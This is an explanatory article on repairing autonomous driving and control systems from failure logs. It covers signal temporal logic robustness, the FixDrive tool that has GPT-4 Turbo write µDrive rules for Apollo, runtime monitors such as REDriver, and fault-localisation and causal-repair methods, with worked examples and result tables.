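# Repairing autonomous systems from records of their failures: replay, specification checks and revised behaviour programs

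## What is a repair loop, and what does each part of it do?

A repair loop is a procedure for correcting an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, a robot or an industrial controller, after it breaks a rule during a run. The loop starts from the log of that run. An engineer or a software tool works out what went wrong, changes the part of the software that governs the system's behaviour, runs the changed system in the same situation (usually in a simulator) and checks the new run against the rule. If the system breaks the rule again, the loop repeats from the new log.

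Software engineers distinguish testing, which shows that a program fails, from debugging, which locates, explains and removes the fault that caused the failure. For self-driving cars, researchers have focused overwhelmingly on testing. In *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) looked for papers published between January 2015 and February 2025 on debugging these cars. Their first search returned 6,641 results, and they kept 15 papers after screening.

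### The parts of the loop

The behaviour program decides what the system does. Its place in the system depends on the design. A typical driving system has a perception module that combines camera and laser data, a localisation module that works out where the car is, a planning module that lays out the next stretch of path, and a control module that turns the path into steering and speed commands. The planning module makes most of the decisions. In Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, that module first classifies the situation (such as following a lane or handling a traffic light) and then applies settings specific to it. In a smaller controller the behaviour program may be a state machine, and in other systems it is a trained neural network.

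A scenario is a starting situation that a simulator can run again, made up of the road, the other vehicles and pedestrians, and the weather. Shaw and colleagues point out that the car's modules run hundreds or thousands of times in a single scenario, and that each output changes what the sensors pick up next. The old log alone is therefore not enough to check a revised program. If the new program brakes two seconds earlier, the rest of the log no longer matches the drive. Replay therefore means running the scenario again with the revised program in control.

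The record of a run is a full log of what the car perceived, where it expected other road users to go, what it planned and which commands it sent. Most of this is irrelevant to any one rule. *FIXDRIVE* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns violation records into new driving rules. The system reduces the record to a trace, which contains, for each time step, only the values of the variables that the rule mentions, such as the car's speed or whether another vehicle is within a given distance ahead. The specification is the rule written precisely enough for a computer to evaluate it on a trace.

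The next step is the revision, which can be very small. In *Hype Meets Reality*, Irshad, Valle and colleagues (2026) work on controllers drawn in Stateflow, a tool for building state machines. In one example, the controller changes state when the temperature is either above or below the reference value plus 2, which is true at practically every reading. The revision deletes the "below" comparison, so the controller changes state only when the temperature is too high.

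### What the loop has to achieve

Write P for the behaviour program, s for the scenario, α for the record that P produces in s, and φ for the specification. The notation α ⊨ φ means that α satisfies φ, and α ⊭ φ that it does not. The loop begins with a record for which α ⊭ φ. Its task is to find a revised program P′ such that

α′ ⊨ φ, where α′ is the record that P′ produces in the same scenario s.

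Sun and colleagues set a weaker goal, to "increase the likelihood" that α′ ⊨ φ. They do so because their revisions come from a language model, which produces different rules on different attempts, and because their simulator's behaviour varies between runs.

Even the strict version concerns one scenario. What a passenger wants is a program that satisfies φ in every scenario the car may meet:

for all s in S, the record that P′ produces in s satisfies φ.

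Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, state both problems exactly for the case where the thing to repair is a neural network. Let θ stand for the network's parameters and X for the set of inputs on which the property has to hold. Let f be a function that is zero or positive when the network's output is allowed and negative when it is not. Full repair then means

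minimise J(θ) subject to f(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

J measures the downside of the repair, such as how much worse the network now does its ordinary job. Since X contains infinitely many inputs, the problem has infinitely many constraints. The easier problem keeps the same J but requires f ≥ 0 only on a finite list x₁, …, x_N. Boetius and colleagues deal with single inputs to a network, not whole drives, but the same comparison applies if x stands for a scenario. Replaying one recorded failure is then the easier problem with N = 1.

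Their repair algorithm closes the gap by alternating two steps. It finds parameters that work on every counterexample collected so far (inputs on which the network violates the property), then searches X for a new one. How far the final result can be trusted depends on the tool that does the searching. A falsifier is sound, so any counterexample it reports is real, but it may miss some. A verifier is also complete, so it finds a counterexample if one exists. If it finds none, that proves the network satisfies the property, at least within the verifier's model of the system. The difference often depends on how the tool minimises f. For networks built from ReLU units, a common type, mixed-integer programming can find the lowest value of f over all of X, whereas a falsifier that uses gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum.

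A complete driving system in a simulator is usually too complicated for verifiers, which leaves falsifiers and replays. A single replay gives less assurance than a falsifier because it does not search for failures.

### Writing the rule down: signal temporal logic and robustness

Many of these loops use specifications written in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for describing properties of measured quantities over time. Its simplest formulas are comparisons such as speed < 60. Larger formulas combine these using "not", "and" and "or", and the temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which can have a time window. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines the yes-or-no meaning of each operator. Every formula also has a robustness, a number that measures how far the trace is from getting the opposite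 yes-or-no result. The table gives both, with time windows measured from the current time t, following Sun and colleagues.

| Formula | Holds at time t if | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| speed < 60 | the speed at t is below 60 | 60 minus the speed at t |
| not φ | φ does not hold at t | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | both hold at t | the smaller of the two values |
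| φ or ψ | at least one holds at t | the larger of the two values |
| always φ, window a to b | φ holds at every moment from t+a to t+b | the minimum of φ's robustness over the window |
| eventually φ, window a to b | φ holds at some moment from t+a to t+b | the maximum of φ's robustness over the window |
| φ until ψ, window a to b | ψ holds at some moment t′ in the window, and φ holds from t to t′ | for each t′, take the smaller of ψ's value at t′ and φ's lowest value from t to t′; then take the largest result |

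The operators can be nested. For example, Sun and colleagues express "finish the journey" as a rule that it must always be true that either the car's speed will exceed 0.5 at some point in the next 200 time units or the car is close to its destination. This rule allows a car to stop at a red light but not to get stuck.

Their worked example for robustness is a speed limit, "always speed < 60", in kilometres per hour. On a trace where the speed climbs by 1 at each step from 0 to 90, the margin 60 − speed starts at 60, reaches 0 at step 60 and ends at −30. "Always" takes the minimum margin, so the robustness of the trace is −30, which means the car broke the rule by up to 30 km/h. On another trace the speed peaks at 50, so the robustness is 10 and the car kept the rule with at least 10 km/h to spare.

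A margin of zero does not by itself show whether the rule was broken. At step 60 the speed is exactly 60, which violates "speed < 60" but would satisfy "speed ≤ 60", and the margin is calculated the same way for both rules. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) therefore states only that positive robustness implies that the signal satisfies the formula, and negative robustness that it violates it. Sun and colleagues count zero as a violation.

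A numerical score is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict on whether the car broke the rule, partly for practical reasons. Simulating a controller together with its physical surroundings takes a lot of computation, and often only a single failing test is available. Irshad and colleagues note that a count of passed and failed tests then gives a search very little guidance. With robustness, a revision that brings the car from −30 to −5 counts as progress even though the car still speeds. However, taking the minimum discards information, because a car that touches 90 for one second gets the same score of −30 as a car that drives at 90 for an hour.

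Fainekos and Pappas (2009) also give the number a more exact meaning in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. They compare two signals that satisfy the rule that whenever the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. One satisfies it so narrowly that a little noise is enough to break the rule. They prove that if a signal has robustness ε, every other signal that always differs from it by less than ε satisfies the rule too. So any trace that always differs by less than 10 km/h from the one that peaked at 50 also respects the limit.

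The guarantee covers disturbances of the trace, not of the scenario. If an oncoming car in the simulator arrives half a second sooner, the revised program may execute a different manoeuvre, and the new trace may be far from the old one. Fainekos and Pappas extend the guarantee from one run to many only by assuming that small changes in the starting conditions shift the signal by less than ε. A rule that combines a speed limit with a minimum distance also raises a problem of units, because it takes the smaller of the two values and so compares kilometres per hour with metres.

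Traces also have gaps between samples. *RTAMT* (2025), which describes a tool for monitoring STL formulas on robots and similar systems, represents a signal as a finite list of times and values. An evaluation on such a list either considers only the sampled moments or assumes that each value stays constant until the next one. Either way, a spike between two samples does not affect the computed robustness. Fainekos and Pappas work out how quickly the signal may change, and how closely it must be sampled, for a check on the samples to hold for the continuous signal.

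### Plausible and valid repairs

A repaired program may succeed in replay, with robustness now positive, and still contain the underlying fault. Irshad and colleagues call a repair plausible if it passes the available tests, and valid if it also corrects the fault in line with the intended behaviour. A loop can establish by itself that a repair is plausible, but establishing that it is valid requires knowing what the designers intended. In their study, a software engineer judged this by comparing each plausible patch with the developers' own fix.

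*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, by Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, gives a toy example of a repair that fixes one failure but causes a regression. A program for the greatest common divisor of two numbers never stops when the first number is 0. Given 0 and 55, it should print 55 and end. One possible repair deletes nearly everything and just prints the second number. It passes the failing test, but for 1071 and 1029 it prints 1029 instead of 21, which the original program printed correctly. A second test, on a case that worked before, is enough to expose the regression.

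In driving, a revised program that never leaves the parking space satisfies the speed limit with a robustness of 60, a higher score than any careful driver would get. The "finish the journey" rule would catch this failure, but only if the check includes that rule.

### Where the idea comes from

The habit of feeding each failure back into the search comes from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications. In 2006 Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, let a programmer write a program with holes in it and had a solver fill them. In their notation P is the specification, S the unfinished program, c the contents of the holes and x an input, and the solver has to establish

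∃c ∀x: P(x) = S(x, c),

that is, to find one filling that is right for all inputs. It starts with a single random input and finds a c that works there. A second solver then looks for an input on which this c fails. If there is one, it joins the list, and the first solver looks for a c that works on the whole list. With inputs of m bits the process must end, because there are only 2ᵐ inputs to add. In practice it ended far sooner. For a program that counts the 1s in a 16-bit word, 21 rounds were enough, out of 65,536 possible inputs. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, later gave such loops a general theory, in which termination is no longer certain once the set of candidate programs is infinite.

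That tradition needs a formal specification and a verifier, and most software has neither. Weimer and colleagues showed in 2009 that ordinary tests could replace both. Their tool takes a program, a test that it fails and some tests that it passes, and evolves variants of the program until one passes them all. It repaired ten C programs, totalling 63,000 lines, in under 200 seconds on average. However, passing the tests is a weaker standard of success than meeting a formal specification, as the divisor example illustrates.

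Control engineers had been automating the search for failures. *S-TaLiRo* (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, 2011) presents a tool that runs a control model repeatedly, choosing inputs to minimise the robustness of the run. A run with robustness below zero is a counterexample. A falsifier of this kind can supply a repair loop with records of violations, then search for new violations after the repair.

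### Repairing the program or correcting a single decision

A system can also avoid a violation without changing its behaviour program. In REDriver, an earlier tool, a monitor watches the car's planned path during the drive and adjusts the path when it is likely to break a rule. Shaw and colleagues use an established distinction between healing, which corrects the state of a running system, and repair, which produces new code for all future runs. Healing leaves the fault in the program, so the monitor has to step in again the next time. Sun and colleagues regard such intervention as a last resort, partly because users find its low-level adjustments hard to interpret.

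Offline repair can take minutes to analyse a record, while a moving car has only a fraction of a second to respond. But offline repair needs a recorded failure before it can start, whereas a monitor can act the first time a failure occurs. The two approaches can also overlap. FixDrive's rules change the planner's settings during the drive, when a trigger such as a junction comes up, but they count as offline repair because the language model writes them before the car sets off.

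## How does a violation record become a new set of driving rules?

FixDrive, which Sun and colleagues built on Apollo 9.0, carries out the whole loop. It picks out the violation and an earlier near miss from the record, then sends pictures of both, along with the violated rule, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo. The model generates a short program in µDrive, a language of event-triggered rules that adjust how Apollo plans. FixDrive then tests the program in a replay.

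### Writing a traffic law as a formula

FixDrive takes most of its specifications from a testing tool that Sun, Poskitt and colleagues presented in *LawBreaker* (2022). The tool searches for simulated situations in which a car breaks the law. This requires the law in a form that a computer can check, so *LawBreaker* translates Chinese traffic regulations into signal temporal logic. The same formula works on any map because its variables describe the road from the driver's point of view, such as the colour of the light ahead, the distance to the stop line and whether a vehicle with right of way is in front.

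Article 38 of the regulations covers traffic lights. On yellow, it provides only that vehicles already past the stop line can continue. The formula needs more detail, and its two main clauses must hold throughout the drive:

- If the light is yellow and the car is at the stop line, its speed must rise above 0.5 within 2 time steps.
- If the light is yellow and the stop line is still ahead but less than 3.5 metres away, its speed must fall below 0.5 within 3 time steps.

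The user can change the distances and deadlines. The formula also turns a permission into a duty. A car that waits after reaching the line breaks the formula, although the article allows it to go on without requiring it to. The clause for turning right on red has the same effect. In *LawBreaker*, Sun and colleagues treat such hesitation as inefficient driving that engineers should fix, but a repair loop built on the formula will push a cautious car to move.

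Some regulations are too vague to express in the specification language, such as Article 65, which requires drivers to obey the instructions of ferry staff. Others can be written as formulas but not tested, for example because the simulator's maps lack railway tracks. Apollo violated 14 of the 24 tested laws, and 173 of the generated test cases ended in accidents.

Even a sound formula depends on the code that computes its variables. *μDrive* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes two crashes in which the car turned without yielding. LawBreaker's check missed both violations because its code cannot handle complex right-of-way questions at junctions. The researchers found the violations by inspecting the runs. FixDrive uses the same two situations but checks them against a simpler rule, "no collision". This rule requires the car to stay more than 0.1 metres from everything else, so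 a car that cuts across traffic and misses by half a metre would pass.

### Finding the violation and the near miss

A trace has about a hundred time steps per second, far more than a language model needs to see. To find the two moments that matter, FixDrive computes robustness on longer and longer beginnings of the trace. Write πᵏ for the trace up to step k, and ρ(φ, πᵏ) for its robustness under specification φ. Then

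violation moment = the smallest k with ρ(φ, πᵏ) ≤ 0,

near-miss moment = the smallest k with ρ(φ, πᵏ) ≤ δ,

where δ is a threshold that the user sets. Take the car from the previous section, whose speed climbs by 1 km/h per step under a limit of 60. With δ = 5, the near miss is at step 55, when the margin has shrunk to 5, and the violation is at step 60.

Rules with deadlines need more care than a speed limit, because a prefix can end before the deadline. If the car has three steps to stop and the prefix ends after one, treating the missing steps as a failure would place the violation too early.

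The near miss should show the scene while a driver could still have acted. Whether it does depends on δ, which means different things under different rules. Under a speed limit, δ = 15 selects the moment when the car comes within 15 km/h of the limit. Under "no collision", it selects the moment when another object is 15.1 metres away. The red-light rule applies only within 2 metres of the stop line, so a car further back satisfies it by a margin equal to its distance from the line minus 2. In a worked example in *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024), this margin, called the robustness, is 42 at 44 metres and 6.15 at 8.15 metres. Under this rule, δ = 15 selects the point 17 metres before the line, however fast the car is going.

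*ProbGuard* (2025), a later monitoring paper from the same research group, criticises REDriver's thresholds for putting speeds and distances on one scale. The criticism applies equally to FixDrive's δ.

### From two pictures to a program

The pictures come from Apollo's display. Each shows the car and the road users around it as coloured boxes labelled with their speed and distance, and lines mark the paths Apollo predicts they will take. Side panels show the state of the traffic light, the car's speed and steering angle, and the planner's decisions.

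A text prompt accompanies the pictures and instructs the model to suppose that it is a driver. The prompt describes the weather, explains the colours, states the rule, gives the time between the two pictures and lists Apollo's current settings, such as a maximum planning speed of 72 km/h. For traffic laws, it contains the original legal text. But the replay checks the formula, so the model has to satisfy deadlines and distances that it was never given.

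Apollo cannot act on free-form advice such as "be more careful at junctions", so FixDrive uses a feature of OpenAI's models that forces the output to fit a schema, a formal description of the permitted structure. The schema encodes the grammar of µDrive and describes each event, condition and action in ordinary language, with its units. This guarantees that the program is well formed, but the replay is needed to test whether it helps.

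### How a µDrive rule works

Wang and colleagues designed µDrive so that passengers could tell a car how they like to be driven. A µDrive rule has a name and up to four other parts: a trigger event that starts the rule, conditions that must all be true at that moment, actions that set parameters of Apollo's planning module, and an exit event that ends the rule. One rule in the FixDrive paper starts when the car enters a junction. If the light is green and an obstacle is within 20 metres, the rule sets the cruising speed to 30 km/h until the car leaves the junction.

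GPT-4 Turbo produced a program of two rules for the car that turned across traffic on a green light and crashed. The first rule follows.

| Part | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | `always` | The rule can start at any time step |
| Condition | `front_vehicle_closer_than(10)` | A vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead |
| Actions | `follow_dist(10)` | Follow at a distance of 10 metres |
| | `yield_dist(15)` | Keep 15 metres away when yielding |
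| | `overtake_dist(20)` | Keep 20 metres away when overtaking |
| | `obstacle_stop_dist(10)` | Stop 10 metres short of an obstacle |
| | `obstacle_decrease_ratio(1)` | Set the rate of slowing for obstacles to 1 |
| Exit | none | |

The first rule makes the planner keep larger gaps, which stops the car from cutting in front of the oncoming vehicle, even though the rule contains nothing about turning or right of way. The second rule makes the car stop 5 metres before a red light, which has no obvious connection to a crash that happened on green. A program that passes can therefore contain parts that contribute nothing to the repair.

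The rule also has no exit event. Sun and colleagues describe the larger gaps as applying while a vehicle is within 10 metres, but under µDrive's formal definition, an active rule stays active until its exit event occurs or a live command from the passenger overrides it. On that reading, the first vehicle to come that close would change the car's driving for the rest of the trip.

µDrive also has a policy for rules that disagree. If an active rule sets the maximum speed to 30 and a new rule would set it to 40, the new rule does not start. When several rules could start at the same moment, the definition leaves the order open. Most actions take effect at the next planning cycle, after about 100 milliseconds, but a lane change needs a new route and takes about a second.

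### What happened in the eight scenarios

Sun and colleagues tested FixDrive on eight situations in which Apollo broke a rule in at least 80% of runs. For each record, they asked the model for 20 suggestions and replayed the scenario with each one. The table shows how many runs Apollo passed on its own and with REDriver, the runtime monitor from the previous section. The last two columns give the share of suggestions that removed the violation, first with pictures in the prompt and then with a text description instead.

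| | What the car did | Rule | Apollo alone | With REDriver | Suggestions that worked (pictures) | Suggestions that worked (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turned on green without yielding and crashed | No collision | 0% | 0% | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | Turned left at a stop sign without yielding and crashed | No collision | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | Entered a junction on yellow | Article 38 | 20% | 60% | 45% | 5% |
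| 4 | Entered a junction on red | Article 38 | 0% | 85% | 100% | 15% |
| 5 | Stopped behind an obstacle in the fast lane | Article 44 | 20% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | Drove faster than 30 km/h in fog or rain | Article 46 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | Drove towards a congested junction | Article 53 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | Got stuck behind a stationary vehicle | Finish the journey | 0% | 0% | 15% | 0% |

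FixDrive's main result, a 100% pass rate in all eight scenarios, is not in the table. For each record, the researchers took the suggestion that had succeeded most often and reported how the car drove with it. Because they had already selected these programs for passing, the 100% figure does not estimate how well a new suggestion will do. Across the eight scenarios, 82 of the 160 suggestions (51%) worked.

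For an engineer who can replay every suggestion before using it, a low success rate may be acceptable. In the hardest scenario, where the car got stuck, 15% of suggestions worked. If each new query has that chance independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.15)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80.

Nineteen queries would raise the chance of success above 95%. The 15% rate is uncertain because it comes from 3 successes in 20. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 38%, so the chance of success within ten queries could be between 28% and 99%.

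The assumption that attempts are independent fits how FixDrive works. After a failed replay, FixDrive resends the same prompt and samples a new answer, without telling the model how the car behaved under the last program. A later section considers whether such feedback would raise the success rate, and how much a run of passes proves about the program the engineer finally keeps.

The rates were also measured with GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations behind the models of late 2026, so they are poor evidence of how often a current model would succeed.

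Earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues help to distinguish what µDrive can express from how well a model writes rules in it. They intervened by hand in ten scenarios where Apollo passed at most 40% of runs. Some of their µDrive rules, such as slowing to 15 km/h before a junction, came from driving manuals. For traffic jams and right of way, a person gave stop and go commands during the drive. With these interventions, the car passed every run. µDrive was therefore expressive enough for such situations when a person watched the road, and FixDrive tries to remove the need for that person.

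### Pictures, text and cost

The text-only prompts did much worse, producing 29 working suggestions out of 160, compared with 82 for the image prompts. Twenty of the 29 came from the fog scenario, where the car only needs to slow down. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of describing positions in words. The text prompts also produced longer answers, which suggests that the model added needless rules. The prompts may have differed in content too, since the text listed variables from the trace, while Apollo's display also shows predicted paths and the planner's decisions. The experiment therefore shows that this display was a better prompt than this description, but not that images are generally better prompts than text.

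The paper's title gives the price as $0.08 per violation, which is the cost of one suggested repair. At the time, GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each query in the first scenario used 7,352 input tokens, which cost 7.4 cents, and 179 output tokens, which cost half a cent. Where only 15% of suggestions work, an engineer needs between six and seven on average, so a working repair costs about 50 cents.

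Preparing the record takes longer than querying the model. Building the trace took between 1 and 9 minutes, finding the two moments took 2 to 3½ minutes, and a query took 9 to 23 seconds. The slowest of the eight cases took just under 12 minutes in total. These times exclude the replays needed to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Further suggestions for the same record reuse the trace and the pictures, so each one requires only a new query and its replays.

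### How much depends on the threshold

Sun and colleagues also varied δ, giving FixDrive ten queries per scenario at each setting. It found a working program in four of the eight scenarios at δ = 1, five at δ = 5, seven at δ = 10 and all eight at δ = 15. At δ = 20, 25 and 30, it found one in six scenarios each time.

The first scenario shows why. With a small δ, the car is already blocking the other vehicle in the near-miss picture, so that picture adds little to the crash picture. With δ = 20, the car has not begun to turn and nothing looks wrong yet. In the fog scenario, the choice of δ makes no difference, because the weather is the same in every picture and the violation picture already shows the speed.

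Some of the failures could be due to chance. In the stuck-car scenario, even the best setting would fail all ten queries about one time in five. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the first scenario, where six of the seven settings failed. If the true success rate were 30%, ten queries in a row would fail about 3% of the time.

A larger concern is that the researchers chose δ = 15 on the same eight scenarios they then used for the main results. The experiment doesn't show that 15 would suit other scenarios, and there is little reason to expect it to, because the meaning of the number changes from rule to rule.

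### The comparison with REDriver

REDriver corrects a planned path by first finding the earliest step at which robustness falls below a threshold, much as FixDrive searches a record. It then computes how strongly each variable at that step affects robustness, using smooth approximations of "minimum" and "maximum" so that derivatives exist. Finally, it changes the most influential variable that the car controls.

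In the red-light example, the plan puts the car 8.15 metres from the line after 6 seconds, with a robustness of 6.15. With a threshold of 10 and a gradient of 0.5 for the distance to the line, the correction is (10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7 metres. REDriver moves that one planned position back by 7.7 metres. The rest of the plan, in which the car crosses the line two seconds later, stays unchanged until Apollo plans again.

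The method is fast, averaging under 2.5 milliseconds per check, and very effective at some junctions. In their own tests of REDriver, Sun and colleagues ran three junction scenarios 100 times at each robustness threshold. At one junction, passes rose from 18 to 96 with a threshold of 0.9, then fell to 35 with a threshold of 1.0. Many harmless plans have a robustness of exactly 1, so at the higher threshold REDriver rewrote 43% of all plans instead of 4%. At a busy T-junction, the best threshold raised passes only from 45 to 55, partly because Apollo's emergency stop command overrides the corrected path.

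In the FixDrive experiments, REDriver had no success in four of the eight scenarios. Sun and colleagues attribute the first of these failures to Apollo's prediction that the other vehicle would not be in the way. REDriver relies on the same prediction, so it does not predict a violation. A µDrive rule changes the distances that the planner uses before it decides whether to go.

FixDrive's 100% is not directly comparable with REDriver's figures, because FixDrive's programs had already passed replays of the same scenario they were tested on, while REDriver had no such trial. A rougher but more even comparison is between REDriver and a single untested suggestion from FixDrive. REDriver then does better in the yellow-light scenario (60% against 45%) and the fast-lane scenario (100% against 20%), the two tie in fog, and FixDrive does better in the other five. REDriver is therefore the safer choice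 when nobody can test a repair first, at least for the rules it handles well.

*ProbGuard* tries to replace REDriver's mixed scale with a probability. Its monitor learns from 30 recorded runs per scenario how the car tends to move between a small number of abstract states, then estimates the chance that the car will keep to the rule. When set to sound the alarm if that chance fell below 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms on a set of safe runs. At that setting, it warned earlier than REDriver's most cautious setting in two of seven scenarios, at the same time in two and later in three. Stricter settings gave much longer warnings but raised false alarms on 75% of the safe runs at a 50% threshold and on all of them at 70%.

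### All the repairs at once, on ordinary roads

A rule that gets a car past one junction might make it drive worse elsewhere, so Sun and colleagues tested the 22 different programs that FixDrive had produced for the eight scenarios. They ran them in 269 official Apollo scenarios on three maps, including lane changes, U-turns and pedestrian crossings.

| | Apollo alone | With the 22 programs |
|---|---|---|
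| Completed journeys, out of 269 | 244 | 253 |
| Accidents | 9 | 8 |
| Average speed on the three maps (m/s) | 3.31, 2.58, 4.10 | 3.76, 2.84, 4.59 |
| Average time standing still (s) | 15.56, 6.95, 13.95 | 12.63, 4.48, 6.00 |
| Average closest distance to an obstacle (m) | 6.74, 6.85, 4.06 | 6.90, 7.45, 4.39 |

The car completed every journey it had completed before, plus nine more. In some of the new ones, the larger following distance left it enough room to pull out around a stationary vehicle. A difference of one accident is too small to support a conclusion, and according to the researchers, other road users ran into the car from behind in the remaining eight accidents.

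The car's peak acceleration also rose on all three maps. Estimated energy use rose by 11% on one map and 33% on another, and barely changed on the third. These estimates are doubtful because the printed formula adds up changes in kinetic energy, so speeding up and slowing down would cancel out. The reported figures must come from some other calculation.

More seriously, the researchers counted journeys and accidents on these roads but did not report whether the car obeyed the traffic laws. A program that fixed a red-light violation at one junction could have caused a different offence at another without changing either count. The 22 programs were also loaded together, and if two of them set different following distances, µDrive lets the one that starts first block the other. Good results for the whole set therefore do not show that each program works as intended.

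### Later work with the same scenarios

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a more general language for constraining AI agents and reuses FixDrive's eight scenarios. With FixDrive's rules rewritten in this language, the car again passed every run. In a second experiment, OpenAI's o1 model wrote one rule for each of the six specifications without using the violation records. It worked from the text of the law, a description of the system and a few sample rules. Its rules prevented the violation in five of the eight scenarios. Its rule for collisions made the car brake to a sudden stop whenever an obstacle came within five metres, which may prevent a crash but is a poor way to drive.

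o1 failed in the two traffic-light scenarios and the fog scenario. All of FixDrive's suggestions had worked in two of these, entering on red and speeding in fog. But o1 solved the fast-lane and stuck-car scenarios, where FixDrive's success rates were lowest. For fog, o1 limited the speed to 30 km/h only in the fast lane. A picture of the car speeding in another lane would have exposed that mistake, which suggests one way a record can help. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different models and o1 had no series of 20 attempts.

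Other researchers still learn from failures but no longer write rules by hand. *ADReFT* (2025) trains a model to repair decisions during the drive, partly because the traffic rules behind earlier tools do not carry over directly to CARLA, another simulator. *RefineDrive* (2026) uses failures to retrain the driving model itself, so no separate repair step runs on the road. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) works on the specifications instead, using language models to derive driving requirements from Chinese traffic law because writing them by hand in formal logic is slow and hard to scale.

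## How does the loop find what caused the failure?

A specification check shows when the system broke a rule, but the mistake usually came earlier. Suppose a car is doing 72 km/h (20 metres per second) and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it starts braking 30 metres from a stationary lorry, it hits the lorry two seconds later at 36 km/h. The end of the record shows the car correctly braking as hard as it can. The behaviour to revise came before the car was within 40 metres of the lorry. FixDrive's near-miss picture shows an earlier moment, but FixDrive chooses it by the margin on the rule, whether or not anything had gone wrong by then.

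*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects Apollo failures in which up to 5 seconds, or 500 time steps, passed between the faulty behaviour and the visible failure. The fault can also be in a different module from the one that seems to malfunction. In one real case, Apollo stayed behind an almost stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake. The planner's decision was reasonable given the prediction module's forecast that the vehicle would get in the way. The fault was in a filter inside the prediction module, which has over 29,000 lines of code. The filter should have discarded only forecasts in which a nearby vehicle changes lane, but because a condition was missing, it also discarded forecasts in which the vehicle keeps its lane.

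### Comparing failing and passing runs

Spectrum-based fault localisation is a statistical method from ordinary software engineering. It records which parts of a program each run executes, then ranks the parts by how strongly they are associated with failure. A well-known ranking formula, Tarantula, gives a program part e the score

suspiciousness(e) = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P),

where f of the F failing runs executed e, and p of the P passing runs did. A part that only failing runs execute scores 1, and a part that only passing runs execute scores 0.

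In an invented example, a driving program has a fault in its code for turning across traffic, and two of its runs fail while four pass.

| Program part | Failing runs that executed it | Passing runs that executed it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 |
| Turning across traffic | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 |
| Emergency stop | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 1 / (1 + 0) = 1 |
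| Parking | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 / (0 + 0.5) = 0 |

The emergency stop ranks first and the faulty part second. The car executes the emergency stop when a crash is already close, so the stop is a consequence of the failure. The formula measures only association, so a consequence can rank above the cause.

The method works even less well on driving systems, because most modules run in every scenario and so most of their code scores 0.5. Counting individual calls instead of whole runs would separate the modules better, but Shaw and colleagues point out that it is hard to define which of the thousands of calls in a run were correct. The formula also needs passing runs to compare with failing ones, and a repair loop may have only one violation record. Zheng and colleagues left spectrum-based methods out of their experiments for this reason.

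Delta debugging needs only one failing test. It repeats the test with pieces of the input removed and keeps each removal after which the test still fails. Applied to a scenario, it might show that the crash depends on the oncoming van but not on the rain or the parked cars. This simplifies the case but does not identify which part of the program is wrong.

### Changing a behaviour and running again

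A counterfactual method tests a suspected cause directly by changing one behaviour, running the scenario again and checking whether the violation disappears. This simple test fails when there are two faults and each is enough to cause the crash. If a car detects the lorry too late and also brakes too weakly, it still crashes when only one fault is corrected, so the test wrongly rules out both as causes.

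The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that handles such cases. As Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, explain it, a behaviour caused a violation if it meets these conditions:

- The behaviour and the violation both occurred in the run.
- With a different behaviour the violation would not have occurred, if necessary after changing some other circumstances too. Under those changed circumstances, the original behaviour must still lead to the violation.
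- No smaller part of the behaviour meets the first two conditions.

To test whether the late detection was a cause, we first correct the brakes. The crash then depends on the detection, so the late detection counts as a cause. By the same argument, the brakes count as a cause too. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour use the definition to look for a controller's earliest bad decision. Their method searches a set of execution traces for one in which the decision was different and the failure did not occur, then checks that the original decision leads to the failure in every comparable trace.

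Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, turn the definition into a repair method. Their test case is the mountain car, a standard control problem. A car with a weak engine starts at the bottom of a valley and has to back up the left slope to gain enough speed for the right one. The specification requires it to reach position 0.45 in fewer than 110 time steps. A trained neural network reads the car's position and velocity and outputs a push between −1 and 1, and from the given start it misses the deadline. The method treats the network as a black box:

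1. It replaces the network with a table. Positions and velocities fall into 18 × 14 = 252 cells, and each cell holds one of 20 levels of push. A simulation confirms that the car still fails when the table is in control.
2. It fills the table at random and simulates the result, repeating this until a table gets the car to the top in time.
3. It moves the entries of the working table back towards the original ones, simulating as it goes, and keeps each move after which the car still succeeds. The differences that remain are the cause, and the final table is the repair.

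The first repair changed 153 of the 252 cells. The third step took two and a half hours on one processor core, or 83 minutes with a faster search. Simulation took up nearly all of that time.

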